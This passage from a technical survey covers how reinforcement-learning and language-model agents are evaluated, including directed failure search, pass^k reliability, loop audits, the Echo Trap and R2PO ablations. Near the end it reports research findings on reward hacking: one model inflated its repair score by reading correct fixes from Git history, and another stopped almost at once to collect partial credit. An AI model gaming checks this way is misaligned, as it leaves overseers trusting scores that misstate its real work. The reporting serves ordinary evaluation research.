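When none of the risky policy's twenty sampled rollouts fails, every return is 1. The sample mean and the worst-5% average are both 1, twice the steady policy's 0.5, and the standard deviation is 0 for both policies. The traces also contain no failure, though a careful reader might notice a near miss, such as a robot that stumbles and recovers.

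Choosing among candidates makes the problem worse. If an optimiser tests ten policies that are all as risky as this one, there is a 99% chance that at least one completes its 20 rollouts without a failure. Selecting the highest score will then favour a policy that was just lucky. Fresh rollouts of the chosen policy would give an unbiased score, though they could miss the failure again.

A clean record rules out high failure rates. If the failure rate is 14%, 20 runs will all be clean about 5% of the time, so 20 clean runs exclude only rates above about 14% at 95% confidence. Excluding rates above 1% takes 299 clean runs, and in general excluding rates above a small $p$ takes about $3/p$. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker that thinks the harm of one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. By the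 $3/p$ rule, showing at 95% confidence that such accidents happen less than once per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without one.

### Searching for failures deliberately

Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand and found that it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who chose starting positions at random needed more than 300,000 episodes, more than training had used, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall.

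They instead trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide examples, so they used records from earlier in training, when it fell more often. The search draws many random starting positions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats with new draws until the agent fails. For the median agent of five, the expected number of episodes needed to find a failure dropped from 110,000 to 33. In a driving simulator, it dropped from 1,000 to 5.

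*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. Directed testing makes failures look more common than they are because it targets them. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling: if the test makes a dangerous start ten times as frequent as normal, each failure from that start counts as a tenth of a failure. On the humanoid, they needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, compared with 510,000 for random testing. They also used the estimates to choose among 50 saved versions of the humanoid. In random testing, 36 of these never fell, so there was no basis for choosing among them. Using the directed estimates, they picked a version that was more than three times as robust.

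The predictor needs a record of which starting positions led to falls, which a list of returns doesn't provide. With that record, old traces can indicate where to look for failures that haven't occurred yet. The main assumption is that weaker versions of an agent fail in ways related to how the finished agent fails. If the finished agent has a new way of failing, the predictor may rate the relevant starting positions as safe and steer the search away from them.

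Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) apply directed testing to language models in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They generate about 100,000 variants of each of nine arithmetic word problems by changing names and numbers, and find that failures cluster on a few values. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b-low's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their procedure samples some variants, shifts the sampling towards values that occur in the failures, and repeats. In the best case, it matched the precision of random testing with 156 times fewer model runs. On one problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a 2.4-fold difference.

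Uesato and colleagues had considered this procedure, the cross-entropy method, but rejected it because the humanoid fell too rarely to guide the sampling. The failures Kim and colleagues studied occurred once in a few thousand attempts, and they excluded combinations of model and problem with too few failures to analyse. The method therefore works for rare failures that still turn up by chance in a feasible number of initial attempts.

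Other work uses ordinary samples to predict behaviour over a much larger number of uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this for risks that grow as more people use a model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance of a harmful response to each of 7,725 requests, then uses 30% of the requests to forecast the worst cases among the rest. The forecasts were reliable, but the requests were made up of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals. A random split probably puts paraphrases of the same original in both groups, so the test is easier than forecasting for unfamiliar requests.

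Directed sampling is now used for training as well as testing. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) use predicted risk to choose the scenarios a robot policy learns from. They report 59–67% fewer failures than their baselines in walking and object handling. They reweight the data so that dangerous scenarios don't count too heavily, but note that reweighting can't supply scenarios that were never selected.

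Concentrating training on failures can also reduce performance on ordinary cases. In a small classification test with a fixed amount of training data, He and colleagues replaced varied ordinary examples with varied difficult ones. Accuracy on difficult regions that the original data had not covered rose from 45.4% to 77.2%, while accuracy on ordinary cases fell from 92.4% to 70.8%. Their robot systems therefore keep the original policy alongside the retrained one and use a risk score to choose between them.

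### Spread between training runs

Training the same algorithm again with different random numbers can produce a different policy, which adds a separate kind of spread to the spread between rollouts of one fixed policy. Suppose ten training runs of one algorithm yield nine policies that always succeed and one that always fails, while ten runs of another yield policies that each succeed 90% of the time. If a researcher pools all the episodes, both algorithms have a 90% success rate. A few test episodes are enough to identify the first algorithm's bad policy and discard it, but every policy from the second will keep failing one time in ten.

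Chan and colleagues measured the two kinds of spread separately, as well as how much performance varied within a single training run. They trained five algorithms for controlling simulated bodies, 30 times on each task, and ran every finished policy for 30 rollouts. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, but their finished policies did relatively poorly on both spread and tail risk across rollouts.

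A "±" in a table of results may refer to either kind of spread. If it describes variation between the average scores of separate training runs, it doesn't show how often any one policy fails.

### How often language-model agents repeat a success

Language-model agents usually face many different tasks, and an agent that solves a task once may not solve it again. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed. The older pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on retail tasks was under 25%.

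For a single task with success probability $p$ and independent attempts, pass^k is $p^k$. A 90% success rate gives a pass^8 of only 43%. Over $M$ tasks with success probabilities $p_i$, it is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^k,$$

which depends on how success varies between tasks as well as on the average. An agent that solves every task half the time has a pass^20 of about one in a million. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others has a pass^20 of 50%. Both have a pass@1 of 50%.

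Real agents differ in this way. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each. An attempt succeeds only if it leaves the database in exactly the right state. The last three columns below show numbers of tasks.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
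|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same success rate, but Astra solved more than three times as many tasks on all 20 attempts. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, compared with 71% for Astra. Kimi-K3 may be the better choice if someone can check each result and try again, while Astra is better if the first result has to be used. A task solved 20 times out of 20 could still have a failure rate of up to about 14%.

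The pass^20 figures are slightly too high. The unbiased estimate for each task is the share of possible sets of $k$ recorded attempts in which all $k$ succeeded. With $k = 20$ and 20 attempts per task, the average across tasks is the share of tasks that the model solved every time, which is 45.6% for Astra and 13.4% for Kimi-K3. Li and colleagues instead raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes contributes 0.36 instead of 0. They chose this because the unbiased estimate can't distinguish between models on tasks with few successes.

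More attempts at each task don't always make the average much more precise. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of a mean success rate over $M$ tasks with $N$ attempts each:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{N}\right).$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true success probabilities between tasks. Extra attempts shrink only the second term. For Kimi-K3, the published standard error of 1.55 percentage points implies that the second term is at most about a tenth of the variance, so the rest comes from which tasks happen to be in the test. Astra is more consistent across attempts at the same task, but its standard error is larger, at 2.03 points, because its success probabilities vary more between tasks.

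Luck matters more with a single attempt per task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software problems, and collected 60,000 traces. Scores for a single pass through the tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. The variation persisted when they set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is, to zero. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solutions. An agent using the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. For an agent using Devstral-2, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

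Newer models still solve many more tasks at least once than they solve every time. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate real products, Kimi-K3 solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 58.8% all three times (pass^3). A low pass^k can also reflect consistent failure rather than erratic behaviour. On one type of task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero because the same failures recurred across attempts.

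Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from success. They score each task as $(2p_i - 1)^2$, where $p_i$ is the agent's success rate on task $i$, and average the scores over tasks. The score is 1 for a task the agent always solves or always fails, and 0 for one it solves half the time. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They exclude safety violations from their overall reliability score because an average could hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

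Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to take similar kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compares the sequences of tools that agents called in 1,140 traces. Where the sequences were similar across attempts, 90.2% of results were correct, compared with 61.2% where they varied more. Differences in the details of a call, such as the wording of a search, did not predict errors. The link between similar sequences and correct results is a correlation, and easier tasks could produce both.

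Li and colleagues also used traces to sort failures by type. In 97% of GPT-6 Astra's failures, the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup. An older model, o3-pro, successfully changed the database but left it in the wrong state in 28% of its failures, compared with 2% of Astra's. Each label comes from the first in a list of fixed rules that fits the trace, so it describes visible behaviour but doesn't establish what caused the failure.

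## Behaviour found by auditing recorded runs

Li and colleagues read traces that the agents had already produced and sorted the failures. Other audits measure how often agents repeat themselves, reread the same files or make an early choice that turns out badly.

As on FrozenLake, some of this behaviour leaves the score unchanged, and some lowers it without revealing the cause.

### Counting loops

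*TIDE* (2026) treats a trace as a path through the environment's states. A cycle is a stretch of the path that starts and ends in the same state and visits no state twice in between. A single action that changes nothing, such as walking into a wall, also counts as a cycle. One cycle can be reasonable, since an agent may need to back out of a dead end. It becomes a loop when the agent immediately repeats it with the same states and actions. The loop ratio is

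$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{\text{actions spent repeating a cycle}}{\text{all actions}}.$$

The first pass through a cycle doesn't count toward the loop ratio. In a 100-step failure, FrozenLake's circling policy repeats its pair of moves 48 times after the first pass, so its loop ratio is 96%.

The counting procedure printed in *TIDE* is narrower than this definition. It overwrites its record of the last cycle each time the agent revisits a state, so it would count repeated actions that change nothing but miss an agent moving back and forth between two squares. If the code used for the paper works the same way, the reported figures are underestimates.

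The study measured 17 models on five text-based tasks. The table gives loop ratios for seven of the models, with FrozenLake success rates in the last column.

| Model | Stacking blocks | FrozenLake | Sudoku | Household chores | Online shopping | FrozenLake success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 51.0% | 63.3% | 15.7% | 10.4% | 17.5% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.2% | 5.4% | 14.7% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 12% |
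| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 15.8% | 32.0% | 22.5% | 0.3% | 36.7% | 59% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 1.0% | 37.7% | 4.2% | 0.5% | 5.7% | 61% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 5.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 35.7% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The largest models hardly ever looped. *TIDE* concludes that larger models within a family consistently loop less, but the table shows an exception on FrozenLake, where the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model looped more than the 4-billion-parameter one. Looping also varied by task. Phi-4-reasoning rarely looped on FrozenLake but spent more than a third of its shopping actions in loops.

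An agent that rarely loops can still fail. Llama-3.1-8B looped in only 5.4% of its FrozenLake actions and reached the goal on 12% of the maps, while Qwen3-4B looped in 32.0% and reached it on 59%. Most of Llama's failures must have had some other cause. *TIDE* describes avoiding loops as necessary but not sufficient for efficient problem solving. The evidence that it is necessary is a correlation in which four models had worse results on tasks where they looped more. Part of that correlation is expected whatever the cause, because a successful run ends while a failing one continues and has more time to loop.

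*TIDE* applies the same measure to recordings that other researchers had made of agents operating a computer through screenshots. It treats two screenshots as the same state if an image model rates them as almost identical. The score is the share of tasks solved so far, averaged over the step budget, so solving tasks earlier raises it. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, UI-TARS-72B-DPO scored 26.3 on runs without loops and 5.3 on runs with them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 9.0 without loops and 6.9 with them.

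Clicks made up about half of the looping actions for most of these agents, which suggests that they kept missing the target button. Difficult tasks could also cause both the loops and the low scores. Across agents, the pattern can reverse. An agent that combined GPT-4o with a smaller model for clicking looped in 36.8% of its OSWorld actions and scored 15.8 overall, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B looped in 4.6% and scored 5.9.

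### Loops in a mechanical puzzle

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) tested language models on a lockbox, a puzzle with four moving parts that block one another. The agent has to find out which parts block which by trying to move them. It succeeds if it moves the target part within 20 actions.

In a simulated version, GPT-4o received a written description of each part's position. The researchers sometimes falsified the description to show the opposite of the last action's effect. They ran 30 trials at each of seven error rates from 0% to 60%. The success rate rose from 23.3% with accurate descriptions to about 66% when 40% were false, then fell at higher error rates.

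Zenkri and Brock looked for loops to explain why false information might help. They defined a loop as a sequence of at least three actions that occurs twice or more in one trial. The repeats needn't be consecutive. If an agent tries parts A, B and C, does something else, and then tries A, B and C again, it has looped by this definition but not by the one in *TIDE*. About 80% of trials with accurate descriptions contained a loop, and the share was about 26% lower at the 40% error rate. The correlation between the share of trials with loops and the success rate was −0.69.

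A correlation of that size accounts for about half of the variation in success. The researchers set the error rate themselves, so there is good evidence that errors changed the success rate in this puzzle, but they didn't set the number of loops. When a part won't move, the description stays the same and the model may repeat its last plan, so a false change in the description could prompt it to try something else. But errors might help in another way, and an agent that solves the puzzle quickly has fewer steps in which to repeat a sequence. Zenkri and Brock present loops as a possible explanation and note that the OpenAI models they tested are no longer state of the art.

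### Wasted steps in runs that succeed

A success rate also leaves out how long each success took. On a physical lockbox with a robot arm, OpenAI's o1 solved eight of ten trials whether it received camera images or an exact description. It needed 11 steps to reach that success rate with images and 15 with the description, though with so few trials the difference could be chance.

A common way to train a software repair agent is to let a stronger "teacher" model attempt many repairs, keep the runs whose final code passes the tests, and train a smaller "student" model to imitate every step. All the retained runs have the same score. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports that 7.6% of those from Qwen3-Coder-480B and 9.3% of those from GLM-5 used all 100 allowed steps without finishing normally, and the code they left behind just happened to pass.

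In the same successful runs, 6.8% and 8.6% of file views, respectively, showed content the agent had already seen. This is only a rough measure of waste, since an agent may have good reason to reread code after editing it.

The researchers then built shorter training runs, using the developer's actual fix to judge which steps made progress but never showing the fix to the student. In successful runs on the same tasks, the share of redundant views fell from 6.7% to 4.7%. When the trained students worked alone on new tasks, the one trained on the shorter runs took 10.3% fewer steps in its successful runs than the one trained on ordinary successes, and its share of redundant views was 19.5% lower. Students therefore pick up some of their teachers' wasted steps, and a filter that checks only the final result does not prevent this.

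The student trained on the new runs also solved more tasks, 50.4% compared with 39.6%, but less waste is only one possible reason. Its training data included tasks that the teacher had failed on its own. When trained on the same number of runs as the ordinary student, it solved 42.4%. The closest test of length alone was to pick randomly among equally useful segments instead of taking the shortest. This made the training runs 7.3% longer, and the student solved 48.8%, or eight fewer of the 500 tasks. With one attempt at each task, that difference could easily be chance.

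### An early choice that the final reward misses

*Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines 29,982 complete runs in which the language model Gemma-4-26B-A4B carried out a simulated field survey. The model chooses its equipment before the environment draws the terrain at random, and keeps it for the whole survey. A choice counts as correct if it suits the most common terrain.

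The terminal reward, given at the end, averaged 0.930 after a correct choice and 0.951 after a wrong one. A learner that used only this number would have almost no information about the choice, and the small difference would favour the wrong one. This is because the reward includes no direct penalty for unsuitable equipment. In surveys with seven or more field turns, the reward averaged about 0.999 after either choice.

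The full-episode return, which also includes the rewards for scans, averaged 3.26 after a correct choice and 1.90 after a wrong one. The gap was 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for the terminal reward. One number per episode is enough to show this difference without reading any traces, as long as that number is the sum of all the rewards and not just the last one.

Neither number measures how good the decision was when the agent made it, because the terrain is drawn afterwards and a sensible choice can turn out wrong through bad luck. The audit shows which score reflects the consequences of the choice, but not whether the agent could have chosen better.

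### The Echo Trap

*EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model manages the training of others. The managing model studies the records of each run and proposes what to change next, while people approve the expensive steps. One of the models trained this way was a four-billion-parameter model learning to repair software.

The researchers tracked progress with BC%, the share of valid runs whose code passes hidden tests that failed before the repair. A run is valid unless it broke down for technical reasons unrelated to the model. For evaluation, they ran the model eight times on each of 77 tasks that were not part of training.

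Between training steps 75 and 125, BC% rose from 29.71 to 33.28, while the average run grew from 36 or 37 turns to 76.3. By step 125, 60.7% of runs were longer than 70 turns, compared with 7.8% at the start of training. The agent had begun to produce long, repetitive runs, a pattern known as the Echo Trap, although the rise in BC% looked like ordinary progress.

Chen, Shi and colleagues used a filter that flags a run if it fits any of three descriptions:

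- **Abandonment:** the agent stops within three turns without editing any code.
- **Idle failure:** the agent edits nothing and gets a correctness reward of zero.
- **Echo Trap:** the run exceeds 60 turns and gets a correctness reward of zero.

The number of flagged runs rose from 23 at step 0 to 194 at step 125. The researchers have no comparable count for step 75, so this increase covers a longer period than the rise in BC%. The totals combine all three patterns, but most of the new cases were probably Echo Traps, because the runs grew longer.

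BC% can rise at the same time because it counts only successes. A run that fails after 76 turns lowers it by the same amount as one that fails after 30.

The improvement in BC% may be partly luck. With eight runs on each of 77 tasks, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 2.6 percentage points, compared with a measured gain of 3.6. The doubling in length is far too large to explain by luck. The shaped reward, which is more finely graded than pass or fail, did fall, from 0.59 at step 0 to 0.45 at step 125. That drop was a sign that something was wrong, but it didn't show that the runs had become repetitive.

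The researchers rejected this version of the model and kept one with a lower BC% of 31.49. The published record of the rejected version stops at step 125, so it doesn't show whether the score would have collapsed later. Longer runs also cost more, which is a reason to reject this version even if its score had held up.

In *CAMEL*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) also rejected the highest-scoring program after looking at behaviour. They had a language model write short control programs for simulated robots, including Hopper, a one-legged robot that is supposed to move forward. A program that only keeps Hopper standing gets a return of about 1,000, so human reviewers watched videos of five candidates and chose one that hopped continuously. Its return was 408, while the highest-scoring candidate got 1,007. The researchers used the chosen program to guide further training but didn't repeat the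 training with the higher-scoring one, so the experiment doesn't test whether the reviewers chose well.

### Finding causes and corrections

An audit can show that a behaviour and a result occur together, but finding out whether one caused the other requires changing the behaviour and running the agent again. In one group of runs that Chen, Zhao and colleagues recorded, a tool the agent needed was missing at first, and the agent declined every time without calling any tool. The rewards still varied between 0 and 1 because of what happened later. A learner that compared these runs would reward some of the refusals and penalise others for no good reason.

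To separate the effect of a choice from later chance, they return to one point in a run, sample eight actions there, and continue four times from each. If $x$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $z$ the reward, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(z \mid x) = \mathrm{Var}_a\big(\mathbb{E}[z \mid x,a]\big) + \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}(z \mid x,a)\big].$$

The variance between the actions' average rewards measures how much the choice matters, while the variance among continuations of the same action is noise. In the missing-tool task, the choice mattered more after the tool became available (0.0267) than before (0.0103). Training only the later response raised accuracy from 14% to 28.3%, while training only the earlier one lowered it to 9.5%. Comparing actions this way gives much stronger evidence than a correlation in old recordings, but it requires an environment that can restart from the middle of a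 run.

Audits can also miss behaviour that nobody thought to count. Early in the work by Chen, Shi and colleagues, a nine-billion-parameter model had a BC% of 48.80, but it was using Git, a program that stores a project's history, to look up the correct repairs. Without access to that history, it scored 31.04. A successful run that copies the answer doesn't fit any of the three descriptions in the filter above, and it needn't contain a loop. The researchers found the problem by noticing unusual Git commands and a sudden increase in response length.

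Even a correct diagnosis may not lead to a useful correction. After finding the Echo Trap, Chen, Shi and colleagues tried to discourage long runs by multiplying the correctness reward by

$$1 - 0.3 \times \frac{\text{turns used}}{\text{maximum turns}}.$$

The multiplier removes at most 30% of the reward, but in both versions that used it, the average run shrank to a single turn and BC% fell to about zero. A version without it trained for hundreds of steps without this collapse. One of the collapsed versions still had an average correctness reward of 0.91. That reward gave partial credit, probably for tests that already passed before any repair, so the model could earn nearly the full correctness reward by doing almost nothing. The multiplier made stopping immediately the option with the highest reward.

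A repeated tool call is easier to correct because a program can detect it immediately. In logs of real interactions, Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that Nemotron-Super-120B repeated an earlier successful call on 30% of the steps they had flagged for study, compared with 0.61% for GPT-4.1 on the same records. They trained Nemotron on those steps, scoring it only on whether its next action was a repeat. Its agreement with GPT-4.1 on whether to call a tool or answer rose from 37% to about 75%. The trained models skipped two or three of 20 necessary calls, compared with two before training.

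## A controlled test on ten small control tasks

R2PO uses a language model to turn findings into a correction, a step that an audit leaves to someone else. Abu Hara and colleagues compared R2PO on ten small control tasks with methods that use only returns. Every language-model method used the same model and the same number of calls and episodes. Differences between their results therefore come from what the model is given and how the method uses its answers.

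### Searching with returns alone

*Prompted Policy Search* (Zhou, Grover and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProPS, the return-only method that R2PO extends. The prompt contains the list of past parameters and scores, the approximate best possible score, and an instruction to explore if the current score is far below it. The language model outputs new parameters and an explanation. A program then runs the new policy for 20 episodes, adds its mean return to the list and prompts the model again. The original tests with GPT-4o ran for 400 rounds, or 8,000 episodes.

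A variant called ProPS+ also describes the task, the reward and the meaning of each parameter, but it still provides no evidence about how a policy behaved. On slippery FrozenLake, the description reduced GPT-4o's best score from 0.57 to 0.19, because the model planned as if the ice weren't slippery. When Abu Hara and colleagues ran both versions with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, the description raised the best score from 0.24 to 0.90. R2PO also includes a task description, which can evidently help or hurt a great deal, so comparing R2PO with plain ProPS tests more than the value of traces.

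### How R2PO revises a policy

Each round of R2PO has four steps:

1. The search call reads the past parameters and scores, as in ProPS, and proposes a policy.
2. A program runs that policy for 20 rollouts and records the traces.
3. The critic call reads the task description, the proposed parameters, the past scores and a package of evidence from the rollouts. It then proposes revised parameters.
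4. The program runs the revised policy for another 20 rollouts and keeps whichever version has the higher mean return. A tie goes to the revision.

The same model makes both calls. A full run has 100 rounds, which comes to 200 calls and 4,000 episodes.

The evidence package contains the median rollout's trace and the return statistics described earlier, along with the same kind of statistics for episode length. It also includes a rule for policies that already perform well. If the mean return reaches a set threshold, such as 480 out of 500 on CartPole, the critic should change nothing or make one very small edit.

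Abu Hara and colleagues chose this summary because all 20 traces together would usually exceed the model's context limit, and because using them all led to incoherent edits in early trials. The Meta-Harness researchers, whose work is described later, found that summaries worked less well than raw traces.

The selection step is a simple rule. If $\theta^{(0)}$ is the proposed policy and $\theta^{(1)}$ the revision, with mean returns $\bar R^{(0)}$ and $\bar R^{(1)}$, then the version kept is

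$$\theta = \begin{cases}\theta^{(1)} & \text{if } \bar R^{(1)} \ge \bar R^{(0)},\\ \theta^{(0)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The trace influences what the critic proposes, but whether the proposal is kept depends only on the return. The history given to later calls includes only the kept parameters and their score. If a critic removed a harmless loop that the reward ignores, the revision would be kept because ties are accepted, but later search calls would have no basis for preferring it.

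### What the critic did on FrozenLake

The slippery-ice policy that scored 0.45 comes from one of these runs. In its median rollout, the agent moved back and forth between squares 9 and 10, then failed after 16 steps. The critic changed only the action at square 10, from down to left, and the score rose to 0.70.

We can check this correction exactly. On slippery ice, a move down from square 10 ends with equal probability in square 14, square 9 or the hole at 11. A move left ends in square 9, 6 or 14, so it can't lead straight into a hole. If $v_s$ is the chance of eventually reaching the goal from square $s$, then

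$$v_{10} = \tfrac{1}{3}(v_{14} + v_9 + 0) \ \text{(down)}, \qquad v_{10} = \tfrac{1}{3}(v_{14} + v_9 + v_6) \ \text{(left)}.$$

Solving such equations for the whole grid gives a 62.5% chance of success from the starting position before the change and 82.4% after it. These figures ignore the 100-step limit, which lowers both. Without the limit, no policy can exceed 82.4%, so the critic had found an optimal policy for that version of the game.

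Part of the critic's explanation was wrong, though. The critic wrote that moving down from square 10 might leave the agent where it was, but all four neighbours of square 10 are on the grid, so the agent always moves. The critic also mentioned an earlier, similar policy that had scored 0.75, so the trace was not its only clue.

In another FrozenLake example, the search call proposed moving up everywhere, which scored 0.00, and the critic raised the score to 0.90. It went back to the choices of an earlier policy that had scored 0.80 and made two further changes, at squares 7 and 11, which it described as ways to avoid falling. Both squares are holes, so neither change could have any effect. On Pong, the critic also used the history when it raised a score from 0.05 to 3.00. It identified that the paddle stayed still while the ball moved away and made the paddle follow the ball, but noted that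 earlier policies had already done this with slightly larger weights.

These examples show that the critic can produce good revisions, but not how much the trace contributed, because the critic could also copy what had worked before.

### Results on the ten tasks

The tasks include balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), balancing pendulums, driving a car out of a valley, swimming with a three-link robot (Swimmer), and small versions of Pong, a maze and the stick-taking game Nim. Each method had ten runs on each task.

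Abu Hara and colleagues report two measures. The training average is the mean return averaged over all the rounds of a run. The best score is the highest mean return in a run. They average both over the ten runs. This table gives training averages for five tasks, including the variants explained below.

| Method | CartPole | Inverted pendulum | Swimmer | FrozenLake | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
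| ProPS | 258.1 | 234.1 | 89.2 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| ProPS+ | 253.1 | 309.5 | 162.1 | 0.37 | 1.22 |
| PureSearch | 337.7 | 466.1 | 131.5 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| ActorSecondPass | 305.0 | 480.1 | 111.9 | 0.07 | 1.03 |
| CriticOnly | 418.2 | 126.6 | 55.2 | 0.31 | 2.06 |
| AlwaysCritic | 377.7 | 141.4 | 111.5 | 0.31 | 1.86 |
| RepTraj | 416.2 | 380.2 | 170.0 | 0.47 | 2.20 |
| ThreeTraj | 432.1 | 194.3 | 109.6 | 0.63 | 1.83 |
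| R2PO | 474.7 | 756.1 | 260.4 | 0.62 | 2.51 |

R2PO had a higher training average than ProPS and ProPS+ on all ten tasks. It also beat the best of seven standard reinforcement learning algorithms on eight tasks, tied on the maze and was slightly behind on the continuous car task. On CartPole, R2PO averaged 474.67, compared with 258.09 for ProPS. It came close to the maximum score of 500 within about 500 episodes, while ProPS+ and the best standard algorithm took about 4,000.

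Abu Hara and colleagues compared R2PO with ProPS, ProPS+ and the best standard algorithm on each of the ten tasks, making 30 comparisons. They used Holm's correction, which makes each test stricter to allow for the number of tests. The difference in training average was significant in 28 of the 30 comparisons, but the difference in best score was significant in only ten, and only one of those was against ProPS+.

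The evidence that R2PO finds good policies sooner and stays near them is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its best policy is better. On several tasks, ProPS+ already reaches or nearly reaches the maximum score, which leaves R2PO less room to improve on it. On others, ten runs may be too few to detect a difference. On the inverted pendulum, for example, R2PO reached the maximum of 1,000 in every run, while ProPS+ averaged 658 with a standard deviation of 444, but the difference wasn't significant after correction.

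The best score also partly reflects luck. On FrozenLake, the average best score is 0.93 for R2PO and 0.90 for ProPS+, although no policy can succeed more than 82.4% of the time. The excess comes from picking the highest of many 20-episode samples. If a run tested a policy with an 82.4% success rate ten times, the highest of the ten scores would average about 0.94. The two revised FrozenLake policies described above differ at only one square where the agent can act, yet they scored 0.70 and 0.90.

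Selection introduces a smaller error of the same kind into each round. If the critic leaves a policy unchanged, R2PO tests it again and records the higher of the two scores. For a policy that succeeds 70% of the time, the recorded score is about 0.06 too high on average. Selection can also reject a good revision. Based on the success rates calculated above, if the critic's correction at square 10 had been tested repeatedly, it would have scored below the original policy about 5% of the time.

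### What the ablations rule out

An ablation removes or changes part of a method to find out what that part contributes. Abu Hara and colleagues used four ablations to test the structure of the loop and compared different forms of trace evidence.

PureSearch makes two proposals from the same history of scores and keeps the better one. It has R2PO's selection step and full budget but no critic. ActorSecondPass makes a second proposal after reading the first one's score, also without a trace. R2PO beat both on every task, so neither the extra calls nor access to the first proposal's score can explain its results.

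Abu Hara and colleagues describe these two as consistently among the weakest methods, but they came second and third on the inverted pendulum, ahead of every trace-based variant except R2PO. They failed badly on the maze and Nim, but both methods appear to use the search prompt, which doesn't describe the task. PureSearch averaged −1.10 on the maze and ActorSecondPass −1.01, close to ProPS at −1.03. ProPS+, which has a task description but no trace, averaged 0.76. The failures are therefore more likely due to the missing description than the missing trace.

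CriticOnly tests whether a better prompt is enough. In a single call, the model reads the task description and past scores, then drafts, criticises and revises a policy without seeing any rollouts. It scored 418 on CartPole, about three quarters of the way from ProPS's score to R2PO's. It scored 127 on the inverted pendulum and 55 on Swimmer, compared with R2PO's 756 and 260. PureSearch also has no traces, but it scored 466 and 131 on those two tasks, so the lack of traces can't be the only reason CriticOnly did poorly on them.

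RepTraj is the simplest variant in which a separate critic reads real behaviour. It gives the critic one trace, from the rollout whose return is closest to the mean, always triggers a revision, and keeps the selection step. AlwaysCritic is the same except that it accepts every revision. RepTraj had a higher training average than AlwaysCritic on all ten tasks, which Abu Hara and colleagues take as evidence that selection is necessary.

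Part of that advantage may come from how the average is calculated. If the training average counts only the version kept in each round, choosing the better of two scores raises it even when the revisions don't help. The best scores are much more even, with RepTraj ahead on four tasks, AlwaysCritic ahead on four, and ties on two. On CartPole, AlwaysCritic's best score was 498.5 and RepTraj's was 487.7. Selection protects a run from bad revisions, but these results don't show that it generally leads to a better final policy.

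No variant has a selection step and a separate critic that is given the task description but receives only the return as feedback. Such a variant would differ from RepTraj only in lacking the trace evidence. The ablations therefore show that the whole combination works better than several of its parts, but not how much of the gain comes from seeing behaviour.

### Salience bias

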